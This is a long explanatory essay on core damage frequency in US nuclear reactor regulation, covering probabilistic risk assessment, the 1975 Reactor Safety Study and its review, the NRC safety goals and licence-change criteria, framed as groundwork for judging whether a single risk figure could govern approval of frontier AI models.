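# Core damage frequency in nuclear regulation and the case for a single risk figure in approving frontier AI

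## What core damage frequency is, and how a number can govern a decision

Core damage frequency (CDF) is the calculated average number of core damage accidents per reactor per year. Core damage means overheating of the reactor's fuel severe enough that escaping radioactive material could harm public health. Such accidents are too rare for engineers to find a plant's rate by counting them, so they calculate it with a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a model that lists accident sequences and estimates how often each occurs and what follows.

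Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021), in *Is Core Damage Frequency and Informative Risk Metric?*, note that US regulators require a numerical CDF before they license a reactor, and that reported values can trigger inspections. They object to this because they think the figure is too low and should not be used in oversight. Governments and AI companies now have to make a similar decision about which powerful AI systems may go into use, and a calculated risk figure is one possible basis for it.

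### How a core overheats

The core of a typical power reactor is a set of long metal tubes packed with uranium fuel and standing in water. Splitting uranium atoms heats the fuel, and pumps push water past it to carry the heat away. Operators can stop the chain reaction in seconds, but the fuel keeps producing heat because the radioactive fragments left in it go on decaying. Just after shutdown, this decay produces 6 or 7 percent of the reactor's full output, or around 200 megawatts in a large plant. The heat falls off quickly, but the fuel must stay covered with water for days afterwards, and most of the pumps that can supply that water need electricity.

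If cooling fails for long enough, the water boils down and uncovers the fuel. The tubes then react with the steam, and the fuel breaks up and eventually melts. Core damage begins before melting does. In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, it began about 40 minutes before, according to *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016). That document is a set of questions and answers from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors.

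### A small event tree

A PRA begins with initiating events, which are disturbances such as a pipe break or loss of power that lead to core damage if protections fail. The analyst draws an event tree for each one, with two branches at every protection, one where it works and one where it fails. Each path through the tree is an accident sequence.

Suppose a plant loses its connection to the electricity grid. Siu and colleagues use a frequency of 0.05 a year for this event, or once in 20 years on average. All the other numbers in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. Diesel generators should start and power the pumps, but they fail 1 time in 100. If they fail, a pump that runs on the reactor's own steam should keep the core covered with water until the power returns, but this pump fails 1 time in 10.

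| What happens after the grid fails | Calculation | Frequency per year | Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel generators work | 0.05 × 0.99 | 0.0495 | Safe |
| Generators fail, steam-driven pump works | 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.9 | 0.00045 | Safe |
| Generators fail, pump fails | 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.1 | 0.00005 | Damaged |

The three frequencies add up to the original 0.05 because every loss of power leads to one of the three outcomes. Only the last row counts towards CDF. It amounts to 5 core damage accidents per 100,000 years.

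Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one accounts for what has already gone wrong. Suppose the plant has two diesel generators and each fails 1 time in 25. If their failures were independent, both would fail together 1 time in 625, about one-sixth of the 1-in-100 figure in the table. But one bad delivery of fuel can stop both at once. The NRC uses this example in its glossary of risk terms and calls it a common-cause failure. An analyst who overlooks shared causes will underestimate the risk.

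To reach the plant's CDF, the analyst adds up the core damage sequences from all the trees. Let a small pipe break occur 0.002 times a year and lead to core damage 1 time in 200, which contributes 0.00001. Let a serious fire occur 0.004 times a year and lead to core damage 1 time in 100, which contributes 0.00004. Then:

CDF = 0.00005 + 0.00001 + 0.00004 = 0.0001 per reactor-year

That is 1 in 10,000. A real PRA adds up thousands or even millions of sequences in the same way. Wortman and colleagues write the calculation more compactly, as the rate of initiating events multiplied by the share that end in core damage. Here the rate is 0.056 a year and the share is about 1 in 560. Most of the difficulty is in estimating the share, since plants have plenty of experience with disturbances but almost none with ones that got through every protection.

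### What 1 in 10,000 means

It does not mean that the plant will have an accident every 10,000 years, or that it is safe for the next 9,999. The figure is an average rate. Under the usual assumption that accidents arrive at random and at a steady rate λ, the probability of at least one within t years is

1 − e^(−λt)

For λ = 0.0001, this gives a chance of 1 in 10,000 for a single year and about 1 in 250 for a 40-year working life. Over 10,000 years, the chance is still only 63 percent. A plant that has run safely for 30 years faces the same chance next year as it did in its first year, as long as nothing about it has changed.

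A rate that seems tiny for one plant adds up across a country. A hundred reactors, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage a year, would together have a core damage accident about once a century. Siu and colleagues estimate roughly half that rate for the US fleet, 0.005 a year, or a 5 percent chance over a decade. The calculation assumes that the fleet doesn't change, which they say is untrue because regulators changed their requirements after the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan.

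They also insist that a PRA makes no predictions, and they compare it to a roll of two dice. Seven is the most likely total, but it comes up only one time in six, so rolling a twelve doesn't show that the probabilities were wrong. That is reasonable, but a gambler can test whether the dice are fair by rolling them a thousand times. Wortman and colleagues point out that a real reactor will suffer at most one core damage accident. This makes "frequency" an odd word to use, because the long run of repeated trials exists only in the model.

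### Two kinds of uncertainty, and one number

Even if an analyst knew that a plant's true CDF was exactly 1 in 10,000, they couldn't say whether the accident would come in the plant's third year, in its thirtieth, or not at all. Specialists call this random variation *aleatory* uncertainty, and no amount of study removes it. In practice the analyst doesn't know the true CDF either, because they have only patchy records of pump failures, a judgment about how operators behave under stress, and a guess at the size of the worst local earthquake. Specialists call this lack of knowledge *epistemic* uncertainty, and better evidence reduces it. Siu and colleagues concede that where to draw the line between the two is partly the modeller's choice.

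Because analysts' knowledge is incomplete, a CDF should be expressed as a distribution, a spread of possible values that are each more or less believable. A point estimate is one number reported for an uncertain quantity, with or without a range around it, and it can leave out much of the information in the distribution. Siu and colleagues give the example of a plant whose analysts are 90 percent sure that the CDF lies between 1 and 100 per million reactor-years, with a distribution of a common lopsided shape. The single most likely value is 1.4 per million. The median, with even odds that the true value lies above or below it, is 10. The mean is 27, raised by the small chance that the plant is much worse than it looks. A regulator who wants one number has to choose among these three correct values, even though the highest is 19 times the lowest.

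Siu and colleagues collected recent estimates of core damage frequency for 61 US reactors. The estimates run from about 4 to 100 per million reactor-years, and most come without any calculated uncertainty. When older studies published a range, it usually reflected uncertainty about the model's inputs but not about whether the model was right, and it excluded accidents outside the model's scope, such as sabotage. The real uncertainty is therefore wider than the published range, by an amount nobody has calculated.

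### Risk as three questions

The people who built these methods did not think that risk was a number in the first place. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, treat a risk analysis as the answer to three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each answer is a triplet of a scenario s, its probability p and its damage x, and the risk is the whole set of them:

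R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}

They thought the popular alternative, probability multiplied by consequence, was misleading. A 1 in 10 yearly chance of an accident that kills 10 people and a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of one that kills 100,000 both work out to one expected death a year. Hardly anyone would regulate the two in the same way, but someone who sees only the product cannot tell which one they have. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, criticizes expected values for the same reason.

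Kaplan and Garrick prefer a curve that shows the chance of exceeding each level of damage. They write that a single number is "not a big enough concept", and that a single curve isn't either, because the analyst is unsure where it runs. The curves for two designs can also cross, when one design has more small accidents and the other has more large ones, and then neither is simply riskier. Someone can still rank them by deciding how much worse a large accident is than a small one, but that is a value judgment, which a single number doesn't show. Kaplan was still making this case 16 years later in *The Words of Risk Analysis* (1997), where he recalled that a Society for Risk Analysis committee set up to define "risk" had worked for four years and then given up.

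CDF counts every accident past a certain threshold equally, regardless of how severe it is. According to Siu and colleagues, Three Mile Island released about 0.55 terabecquerels of radioactive iodine and the 1986 Chernobyl accident released about 1.2 million terabecquerels, but each counts as one core damage accident. The NRC keeps a second figure for large early releases, and it uses CDF as a proxy for part of its numerical safety goals, which concern deaths among the public.

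The list also omits scenarios that nobody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accept this criticism and propose adding an "other" category, estimating its probability from the fact that nothing in it has happened yet. This is logically tidy, but the evidence is thin. As a rule of thumb, N years without an event rule out only rates above about 3/N per year, with 95 percent confidence. The world's reactors had run for some 15,000 reactor-years by the end of 2013. Even if all of them were alike, that record could not rule out an unimagined kind of accident with a rate of 1 in 5,000 per reactor-year, twice the entire CDF of the plant in the example. For a technology with a short history, the estimate for the "other" category would be larger still.

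Siu and colleagues defend the single number because it is clearly defined, easy to compute, and can be compared with a criterion without first absorbing a full uncertainty analysis. They are right about that. Kaplan and Garrick would probably have objected less to the comparison than to a decision based on it alone. In their view, no risk is acceptable in isolation. People accept a risk for its benefits, and because the alternatives are worse or cost too much.

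### Gate, trigger and input

So a good deal depends on what happens after someone reads the number. There are three roles it can have.

A **gate** is a rule under which a number alone decides whether something is permitted. The height bar at a fairground ride is a gate because a child one centimetre too short cannot ride, regardless of how sensible they are.

A **trigger** is a rule under which a number starts scrutiny or legal duties without settling the outcome. For example, an American bank that receives more than $10,000 in cash from a customer must report the deposit to the government. The deposit still goes through, and most such deposits are innocent.

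An **input** is a number that decision-makers weigh with other evidence. A doctor considers a patient's blood pressure along with age, smoking and family history, so two patients with the same reading may get different advice.

The harm from an error depends on how the number is used. At a gate, a wrong number produces a wrong decision, and no later check catches it. If a trigger goes off by mistake, it wastes some time, but if it fails to go off, nobody looks. A doctor with a faulty reading has other evidence that might contradict it. Gates and triggers also give people a reason to manipulate the number. To stay under the reporting threshold, bank customers split their cash into smaller deposits so often that Congress made the practice a crime.

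The NRC calls decisionmaking *risk-based* if it considers only the results of PRA, and *risk-informed* if it considers them together with other engineering insights, such as safety margins and defence in depth. Defence in depth means having several independent protections, so that no single failure causes an accident. The NRC says it follows the risk-informed approach, and complains that people often write "risk-based" when they mean "risk-informed". A gate is narrower than either because it uses only the total, while even a risk-based decision could draw on the whole list of accident sequences.

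A number's official label does not settle whether it is used as an input or a gate. A doctor who prescribes the same pill to everyone with a systolic blood pressure above 140 is using the reading as a gate, even if the guidelines call it an input. The number's role is clearest in cases where it supported one decision and the rest of the evidence supported another.

It is still undecided which of these three roles a risk figure would play for AI. A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time. Its developer trains it on enormous amounts of text and other data, tests it, and then decides whether and how to deploy it, for example by offering it to customers through an app or publishing its files for anyone to run. A deployed model might help someone build a weapon or break into computer networks, or might do serious harm while acting on its own. Deployment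 roughly corresponds to the point at which a reactor would need an operating licence, although a developer can also use a model internally before any customer does. Which of the three roles has CDF played in the decades that regulators have relied on it, and which could a risk figure for a frontier AI model play?

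## The 1975 Reactor Safety Study and the US safety goals

Small-scale tests in 1970 and 1971 suggested that water from a reactor's emergency cooling system might not reach an overheating core in time. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States, tried to keep the results from the public and failed. During the controversy, Senator John Pastore asked the AEC to put numbers on reactor safety, including probabilities, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2006).

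The AEC had little to give him. In 1957 it had published a study of what would happen if half a core escaped into the air near a city, which estimated 3,400 deaths but gave no probability. A 1965 update raised the estimate to 45,000 deaths, and the AEC did not publish it. In late 1971 the agency estimated the chance of major core damage at 1 in 100 million per reactor-year.

### How Rasmussen's team got its number

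Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began the first full probabilistic risk assessment of a reactor in the summer of 1972. It took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. By then Congress had replaced the Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory arm with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which published the work as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known by its report number, WASH-1400.

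The team analysed two plants in detail, one of each main American type. They drew event trees like the one for the loss of grid power and used fault trees to estimate the probability at each branch. A fault tree starts from a failed system, such as a cooling system that delivers no water, and works backwards to the broken pumps, stuck valves and human errors that could cause the failure. An analyst can then use the records of the parts to estimate how often the whole system will fail, even if it has never failed. Where reactors had too short a record, the team borrowed failure rates from other industries or asked experienced engineers for their judgment. They then used a computer to estimate deaths and damage for 140,000 combinations of radioactive release, weather and nearby population.

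The Reactor Safety Study estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Core melt is a slightly narrower category than core damage. The estimate was 5,000 times the Atomic Energy Commission's 1971 figure, and with the 100 reactors expected by 1980, it implied a 1 in 200 chance each year of a meltdown somewhere in the country. But the study team expected the typical meltdown to kill nobody, and put the chance of an accident that killed 1,000 or more people at 1 in 100 million per reactor per year.

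The executive summary emphasized the second finding much more than the first. It estimated that a hurricane would kill 1,000 Americans at once about every 25 years, a fire every 200 years, and an accident at one of 100 reactors once in a million years, the same as a meteorite. It put a person's yearly chance of dying in a car accident at 1 in 4,000 and in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion.

The charts behind these comparisons counted only people who would die soon after the accident. The Reactor Safety Study disclosed this in a footnote, explaining that it had no similar data on delayed deaths from other kinds of accident. The omission matters a great deal for radiation. By the study's own figures, an accident with a chance of 1 in a million per reactor per year would probably kill fewer than ten people early on, but it would also cause 170 cancers a year at first, with most cases occurring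 over a few decades. That could add up to thousands of cases, none of which appear in the charts.

The notes under the charts gave the probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of 5 in either direction. Applied to the core melt figure, this would give a range from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 100,000, but the passage that reports the figure includes no range. The summary left the question of whether the risk was acceptable to "a broader segment of society", but the NRC's press release called the risk "very low" and the report "soundly based and impressive".

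### The Lewis review

Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee on interior affairs, wrote to the NRC with misgivings about the study, particularly its executive summary. In 1977 the agency appointed seven experts, led by Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, to review the study. They included past critics and defenders of it.

Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called event trees and fault trees the best available tool for the job and wanted the NRC to use them more, especially to decide which hazards deserved research and inspection. They were much more critical of the results, and could not tell whether the 1 in 20,000 figure was too high or too low. The study team had ignored operators' ability to improvise in an emergency, which made the figure too high, but had also treated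 common-cause failures poorly, which probably made it too low. The reviewers were sure that the error bands were "greatly understated". They considered a factor of 5 too small but declined to offer a replacement.

One of their examples shows how a narrow band can come out of very little knowledge. Rasmussen's team needed the probability that three neighbouring control rods, which stop the chain reaction, would all fail to go in. A single rod fails about 1 time in 10,000. If the failures are independent, all three fail 1 time in a trillion. If instead 1 in every 100 single failures has a cause that stops all three rods, they fail together 1 time in a million. The team had no good way to choose between these, so they took the geometric mean, the square root of the two probabilities multiplied together:

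√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

The Reactor Safety Study took the geometric mean of 1 in a million and 1 in a trillion, which is 1 in a billion. An ordinary average of the same two figures is about 1 in 2 million, or 500 times higher, and nothing in the evidence favoured one average over the other. The reviewers wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". The procedure also hid the uncertainty, because the later stages of the calculation used a single number instead of a range spanning a factor of a million. The reviewers would have preferred bounds to a point estimate in such cases.

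Operating experience could not settle the matter. The largest commercial reactors had then run for about 300 reactor-years without a meltdown, which by the 3/N rule excludes only rates above 1 in 100 per year. One reviewer, the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could use the method to show with high confidence that the true rate was far below that limit. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, from the electricity industry's research institute, says the study's figures could be too optimistic by at most a factor of 4 and argues that they were probably too pessimistic. Decades later, Wortman and colleagues argued instead that the mathematics of the method biases the estimated frequency low.

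Lewis told the commissioners that the executive summary did not summarize the report. He considered it a public statement that reactors were safe compared with other risks, and he thought nobody should have attached it to the study.

### What the NRC withdrew

The NRC accepted the findings. On 18 January 1979 its chairman sent Congress a policy statement (Hendrie, 1979) in which the commissioners withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the study's executive summary. They also said that they did not regard the study's estimate of the overall risk of a reactor accident as reliable. They gave the same reasons as the reviewers: understated uncertainty, inadequate peer review, and a summary that gave readers too favourable an impression. In the same statement, they still supported wider use of PRA.

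Chilk (1979) passed on the detailed instructions in *Staff Actions Regarding Risk Assessment Review Group Report*. The staff could use the study's probabilities to compare designs, but not as "the principal basis for any regulatory decision". Anyone who asked for the study would now also get the Lewis review.

The month before, Harold Denton, the head of reactor regulation, had surveyed how the staff had used the study. His office found only two cases in which the staff had relied on the study's absolute risk figures, and three issues that needed another look. In most cases, the staff had used the study to support conclusions they had reached in other ways. An NRC lawyer named Lewis, not the Lewis of the review, later sent the results to a licensing appeal board (Lewis, 1979).

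One of the three issues makes this look less reassuring. A consultant to the NRC's safety advisory committee had worried that a plant might lose both of its direct-current power supplies, which run essential controls. In 1977 the staff replied that the chance of a meltdown from such a shared failure was below 5 in 10 million per year. They compared this with the study's total of 5 in 100,000, called the contribution negligible and concluded that the public was adequately protected. After the Lewis review they had to check whether their analysis had used the square-root method. Officially the study's figure was an input, but the risk looked small because the staff compared it with that figure. Denton admitted that nobody could determine from the record how far the study had influenced the staff's views of safety issues.

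Four days after the policy statement, Gilinsky (1979) urged his fellow commissioners in *Commission Statement on the Reactor Safety Study* to publish a short explanation of the NRC's basis for licensing reactors. He thought they should have done so long before.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, ten weeks after the withdrawal, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island. A routine fault stopped the water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling loop. A relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators thought the valve was closed, and they cut back the emergency water when they should have let it run.

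The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island restored the reputation of the Reactor Safety Study, which was best known for calling nuclear plants safe. Regulators had designed their rules around the sudden break of a very large pipe, but Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks, ordinary disturbances and human errors contributed more to the risk. The accident was a small leak made worse by human error. Six months before it, the study's reviewers had complained that the NRC's priorities didn't reflect the team's finding. After the accident, an NRC inquiry under the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin pointed out that the study had identified accidents of this type as leading causes of core damage, and called for more quantitative risk assessment. A presidential commission under John Kemeny asked for further studies of accident probabilities.

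The Three Mile Island accident supported the study's ranking of causes. Rasmussen's team had not analysed a plant of that design, however, and a single accident is weak evidence of whether the rate is 1 in 20,000 per year or several times that. Later PRAs produced similar totals. In 1990 the NRC published new analyses of five plants, including the two that Rasmussen's team had studied, and the NRC Office of the Inspector General gives their results as between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 per year. These results give the original figure some support, but they come from better versions of the same method, not from a count of accidents.

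The study's error bands proved too narrow. In 1984 the NRC reviewed the PRAs completed so far and estimated that core melt frequency was uncertain by about a factor of 10 for accidents that start inside the plant, not counting uncertainty from the analysts' modelling assumptions. For fires, floods and earthquakes, the uncertainty was a factor of 10 to 30 either way. Rasmussen's team had treated the risk from fires and earthquakes as negligible, a conclusion the study's reviewers had already doubted.

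### From deaths to core damage

The Three Mile Island accident also led the NRC to define how safe a reactor should be. The NRC published trial goals in 1983 and a final policy in August 1986, which sets two qualitative goals. The first is that nuclear plants should add no significant risk to the life and health of any individual. The second is that the risk to society should be no greater than that of other practical ways to generate electricity, and should not add significantly to society's other risks.

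The commissioners then gave each goal a numerical limit. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of a fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 percent of the cancer risk from all other causes. The NRC uses these limits as a guide when it writes and interprets its rules, but a plant does not break the law by exceeding one.

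Neither limit is defined in terms of core damage. To check a plant against them directly, an analyst has to model the radioactive release, the wind, the evacuation and the effects of radiation on the body, and Lewis and colleagues had judged this part of the 1975 study unready for use in licensing. In 1990 the commissioners therefore approved a simpler subsidiary objective, a CDF of less than 1 in 10,000 per year.

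Statistics in the 1975 study show roughly how a limit on core damage can stand in for limits on deaths. An American's yearly chance of dying in an accident of any kind was then about 1 in 1,600, so a limit of one-tenth of one percent of that risk is 1 in 1.6 million. A plant that has a core damage accident once in 10,000 years stays within this limit if each accident gives someone living nearby less than a 1 in 160 chance of prompt death. The same calculation for cancer, which the study put at about 17 cases a year per 10,000 people, requires that each accident give them less than about a 1 in 60 chance of cancer. A strong containment building and a quick evacuation may keep the chances that low. CDF does not measure either, so it can stand in for limits on deaths only where someone has checked containment and evacuation separately.

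In September 1997 the NRC's staff proposed to the commissioners that the core damage objective become a fundamental safety goal. There is a good case for this. The Three Mile Island accident destroyed a reactor and much of the public's trust but killed nobody, and goals that count only deaths capture little of that harm. A CDF is also easier to calculate than a death rate. The case against is that core damage matters mainly because of its possible consequences, which CDF does not measure. The commissioners did not make the change, so CDF remained a stand-in for the goals.

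The old argument about error bands also matters in practice under a limit of 1 in 10,000, because Rasmussen's team reported medians, while the NRC compares means with its goals. In a lopsided distribution like the one the team used, a wider band raises the mean even if the median does not change. The table starts from the study's median of 1 in 20,000 and assumes that the analyst is 90 percent sure the true value lies within the stated factor of it.

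| Uncertainty either way | Mean frequency per year | Below 1 in 10,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 5 (the 1975 study) | 1 in 12,000 | Yes |
| Factor of 10 | 1 in 7,500 | No |
| Factor of 30 | 1 in 2,400 | No |

Someone who knows only the headline figure cannot tell which row the plant is in. The reviewers said they didn't know whether 1 in 20,000 was too high or too low. But even if the median was about right, if the band was too narrow, the mean was higher than the study implied, and a plant that seemed to meet the objective might have missed it.

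## Core damage frequency in reactor licensing and licence changes

Wortman and colleagues say that US regulators require a numerical CDF before they license a reactor. This doesn't establish how low the number has to be, or whether the NRC would refuse a licence to a plant that missed the agency's objective of 1 in 10,000.

### What an applicant submits

American developers have long had two routes to a reactor licence. Under the older one, Part 50 of the NRC's regulations, a company first gets a construction permit and later an operating licence. Under Part 52, which dates from 1989, the NRC can certify a standard design once, and a power company can then apply for a combined licence to build and run a plant.

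The requirement that Wortman and colleagues have in mind is in Part 52. eCFR's *§ 52.47 Contents of applications; technical information* lists 28 main items for a design application, and the 27th is a description of the design's PRA "and its results". (The eCFR is the government's online copy of federal regulations.) eCFR's *§ 52.79 Contents of applications; technical information in final safety analysis report* lists the same item for a combined licence, but for the individual plant. Neither item mentions CDF or sets an upper limit for the result, though in practice an applicant who describes the results of a PRA will report a CDF.

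Both lists do set a numerical limit on radiation dose. The applicant must assume that a damaged core has released radioactive material into the containment building, then calculate the dose to someone at the edge of the plant's exclusion area. The dose must not exceed 25 rem in any two-hour period, which is about 40 times what an average American receives in a year. Regulators were therefore willing to set a numerical limit, but they did not set one for CDF. They wrote only that accidents that could release significant amounts of radioactive material should have an "extremely low" probability.

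Under the NRC's guidance for combined licences, the staff judge whether the risk is acceptable by interpreting the PRA along with a separate evaluation of severe accidents. The legal test for a licence is "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" of the public. Siu and colleagues cite a 1999 staff paper in which that judgment also draws on design, construction, maintenance, quality assurance and compliance with the rules. Wortman and colleagues are right that a Part 52 applicant has to produce a number, but at least on paper the number is one input to the decision.

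### Reactors that came before the rule

All the reactors now running in the United States have Part 50 licences, except Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, which started up in 2023 and 2024 with combined licences. Most owners of the older plants got their licences without submitting a PRA. The regulator relied on detailed engineering rules for things such as pipes, pumps and backup power, and had no plant-specific risk figure to consult.

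In 1988 the NRC asked the owners of existing plants to look for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident, and most of them answered with a PRA in the early 1990s. A few reported CDFs above 1 in 10,000. The NRC did not treat this as a violation. It let the plants keep their licences and looked for things to fix. This is better evidence of the number's role than any policy statement, because the CDF and the existing licence supported different conclusions.

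Risk estimates did change the requirements for older plants. Siu and colleagues trace a 1988 rule on total loss of alternating-current power to PRAs, which had shown how much such blackouts contributed to the risk. Every plant now has to be able to keep its core cool through a blackout of a specified length. They also report that the NRC relaxed a rule on combustible gas for some types of containment, because PRAs had shown that the old requirements would not help in the accidents that mattered most. Both changes came from the list of accident sequences, since a regulator could not have learned about blackouts or gas from the total alone.

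### Countries with numerical criteria

In 1999 an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency suggested a CDF of 1 in 10,000 for existing plants and 1 in 100,000 for future ones. Several countries have adopted similar numbers, with varying legal force.

Finland comes closest to using CDF as a pass-or-fail test for a licence. Its Radiation and Nuclear Safety Authority requires the designers of a new plant to show a mean CDF below 1 in 100,000 per year and a frequency of large releases below 1 in 2 million per year. The authority's requirements bind the licensee, although a company may propose another solution if it can show that it would be equally safe. Older Finnish plants do not automatically have to meet the new-plant figure, but their owners must keep making reasonably practicable improvements. India's Atomic Energy Regulatory Board has also used a CDF of 1 in 100,000 per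 year for new reactors, but more as a design target than as a licence condition.

No regulator in these three countries licenses a plant just because its CDF is low. Even in Finland, where missing the CDF figure can block a design, a design that meets it must still satisfy all the engineering rules.

### How a plant gets permission to change

A plant's owner who wants to test a pump less often, or to keep running for longer while a generator is under repair, may need to change the terms of the licence. The number matters more in these decisions than in the original licensing. The NRC published Regulatory Guide 1.174 in 1998 to explain how owners can support such requests with a PRA, and issued its third revision in 2018. The guide sets out five principles:

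1. The change complies with current regulations, unless the owner is openly asking for an exemption.
2. The plant keeps its defence in depth.
3. Safety margins remain sufficient. Equipment should still be able to withstand more than the analyst expects it to face.
4. Any increase in risk is small and consistent with the NRC's safety goals.
5. The owner monitors the plant afterwards, to find out whether the equipment performs as the analysis assumed.

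CDF is used to apply the fourth principle. The analyst runs the PRA twice, once for the plant as it is and once with the change, and subtracts the first result from the second. The reviewer then plots the request on a chart with the plant's existing CDF along the bottom and the change in CDF up the side. Two horizontal lines, at 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 per year, divide the chart into bands.

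| Increase in CDF per year | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Normally does not allow it |
| Between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 | Considers it if the owner can reasonably show that total CDF is below 1 in 10,000 |
| Less than 1 in a million | Considers it without a calculation of total CDF, unless there are signs that the total is well above 1 in 10,000 |

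A second chart does the same for large early releases, with every line ten times lower.

The imaginary plant from the event tree shows how this works. Suppose its owner wants to test the diesel generators less often, and the analyst expects their failure probability to rise from 0.010 to 0.011. The frequency of grid failures (0.05 a year) and the failure probability of the steam-driven pump (0.1) stay the same, so:

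Change in CDF = 0.05 × (0.011 − 0.010) × 0.1 = 0.000005 per year

That is 5 in a million, which puts the request in the middle band. But the plant's total CDF is already 1 in 10,000, so the owner cannot show that it is below that level. If the owner first halved the risk from fires, the total would fall to 8 in 100,000 and the same request could go ahead, although better fire protection does nothing for the generators. Whether this is sensible depends on whether a gain in one kind of safety can make up for a loss in another. The second principle is partly meant to limit such trades.

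Many of the model's errors appear in both runs and cancel out when one CDF is subtracted from the other, so supporters of the method can argue that the change in CDF is more trustworthy than CDF itself. The fire estimate, for example, drops out of the subtraction. But errors in the sequences that the proposed change affects remain. If the steam-driven pump really fails 1 time in 5, the increase doubles to 1 in 100,000, and the request reaches the upper line.

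The lines also involve choices that no calculation could settle. In December 1997, before the guide could be issued, the NRC's senior staff manager put four policy issues to the commissioners in *Final Regulatory Guidance on Risk-Informed Regulation* (Callan, 1997). Two were how to handle very small increases in risk and how to treat uncertainty.

Officially, the NRC treats the lines on the chart as indicative rather than as strict limits, and reviewers are supposed to examine a request more closely the nearer it comes to one. Owners may also use another method, since the NRC says its guide is meant to make decisions more consistent and "does not preclude other approaches". In practice, the upper line probably deters many owners from filing, because few would pay for an application that, according to the guide, will normally fail. The fourth principle gives a number that two reviewers can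 agree on, while the others call for judgment, so there is a constant temptation to let the number decide.

Siu and colleagues report that the NRC has since applied the guide's philosophy and criteria to other decisions, including how often to test equipment, which pipes to inspect and how to protect against fire. Staff also used the guide in 2001 when they considered whether the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had to shut down early for an inspection. When an owner requests a change without a risk analysis, however, the staff estimate the risk only if they see special circumstances.

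### Mean against median

Reviewers compare the mean CDF with these lines, and the choice of statistic can decide the result. In the earlier example from Siu and colleagues, the 5th and 95th percentiles of a plant's CDF are 1 and 100 per million reactor-years. The distribution is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the CDF follows a bell curve. Its median is the midpoint on a logarithmic scale:

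median = √(10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁴) = 10⁻⁵

The 95th percentile of a bell curve is 1.645 standard deviations above the middle, so the standard deviation of the logarithm is

σ = ln(10⁻⁴ / 10⁻⁵) / 1.645 = 1.40

and the mean of a lognormal distribution is

mean = median × e^(σ²/2) = 10⁻⁵ × e^0.98 ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻⁵

Now suppose a regulator sets a limit of 20 per million.

| Statistic | CDF per million reactor-years | Within a limit of 20? |
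|---|---|---|
| Most likely value | 1.4 | Yes |
| Median | 10 | Yes |
| Mean | 27 | No |
| 95th percentile | 100 | No |

The plant is the same in every row. By the analysts' figures, the true CDF has about a 31 percent chance of being above the limit. A regulator would therefore pass the plant if it required at least 50 percent confidence that the CDF was within the limit, but fail it if it required 95 percent.

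In its 1986 safety goal policy, the NRC said it used means because they match normal practice in cost-benefit analysis and are the right quantity to compare with death rates from other causes. Both reasons depend on the mean giving the expected number of accidents. If 100 plants all had this distribution, the best estimate of their core damage accidents per year would be 100 times the mean, or 0.0027. Using the median would give 0.001, which is too low by almost two-thirds because the few bad plants cause most of the accidents. The mean also rises when analysts know less, as a cautious regulator should want.

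That is a good argument, but the mean depends heavily on the part of the distribution that analysts know least about. In this example, the true value has a 5 percent chance of being above the 95th percentile, yet values in that range contribute about 40 percent of the mean. Two competent analysts could agree on everything else about the plant and still get different means because they disagree about the risk from a very large earthquake.

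Using the mean also favours overconfident estimates. Error bands that are too narrow, like those in the 1975 study, lower the mean and can make a plant seem to meet a limit that it exceeds.

Multiplying average failure probabilities can also understate the mean risk. Suppose an accident requires two identical pumps to fail, and the analyst knows their failure probability only to within a factor of 10. If the true probability is high, it is high for both pumps. The mean of the squared probability is then about 7 times the square of the mean (a factor of e^(σ²)), so an analyst who multiplies the average values will get a result that is much too low. The NRC's guide therefore favours carrying the whole distribution through the calculation, though it accepts a shortcut where the owner can show that the effect is unimportant.

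### Estimates for reactors with no history

None of this has decided a case for a new reactor design, because the estimated core damage frequencies are so far below the objective of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. They range from about 2 in a million down to 4 in 100 million, which is 50 to 2,500 times lower. For a design like that, even the 95th percentile in the last example could rise a lot and still meet the objective.

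There are physical reasons to expect improvement. Some of the new designs cool the core with water that flows from tanks by gravity, so they do not need diesel generators in the first few days of an emergency. In the event tree for loss of grid power, this removes the branch where the generators fail. It is much harder to confirm that the improvement is as large as the figures suggest.

Counting accidents cannot verify estimates this low. By the 3/N rule, ruling out a rate above 2 in a million per reactor-year with 95 percent confidence would take 1.5 million reactor-years without core damage, or 3,750 years for a world fleet of 400 identical reactors. Doing the same for the lowest estimate would take 75 million reactor-years, or close to 190,000 years for that fleet.

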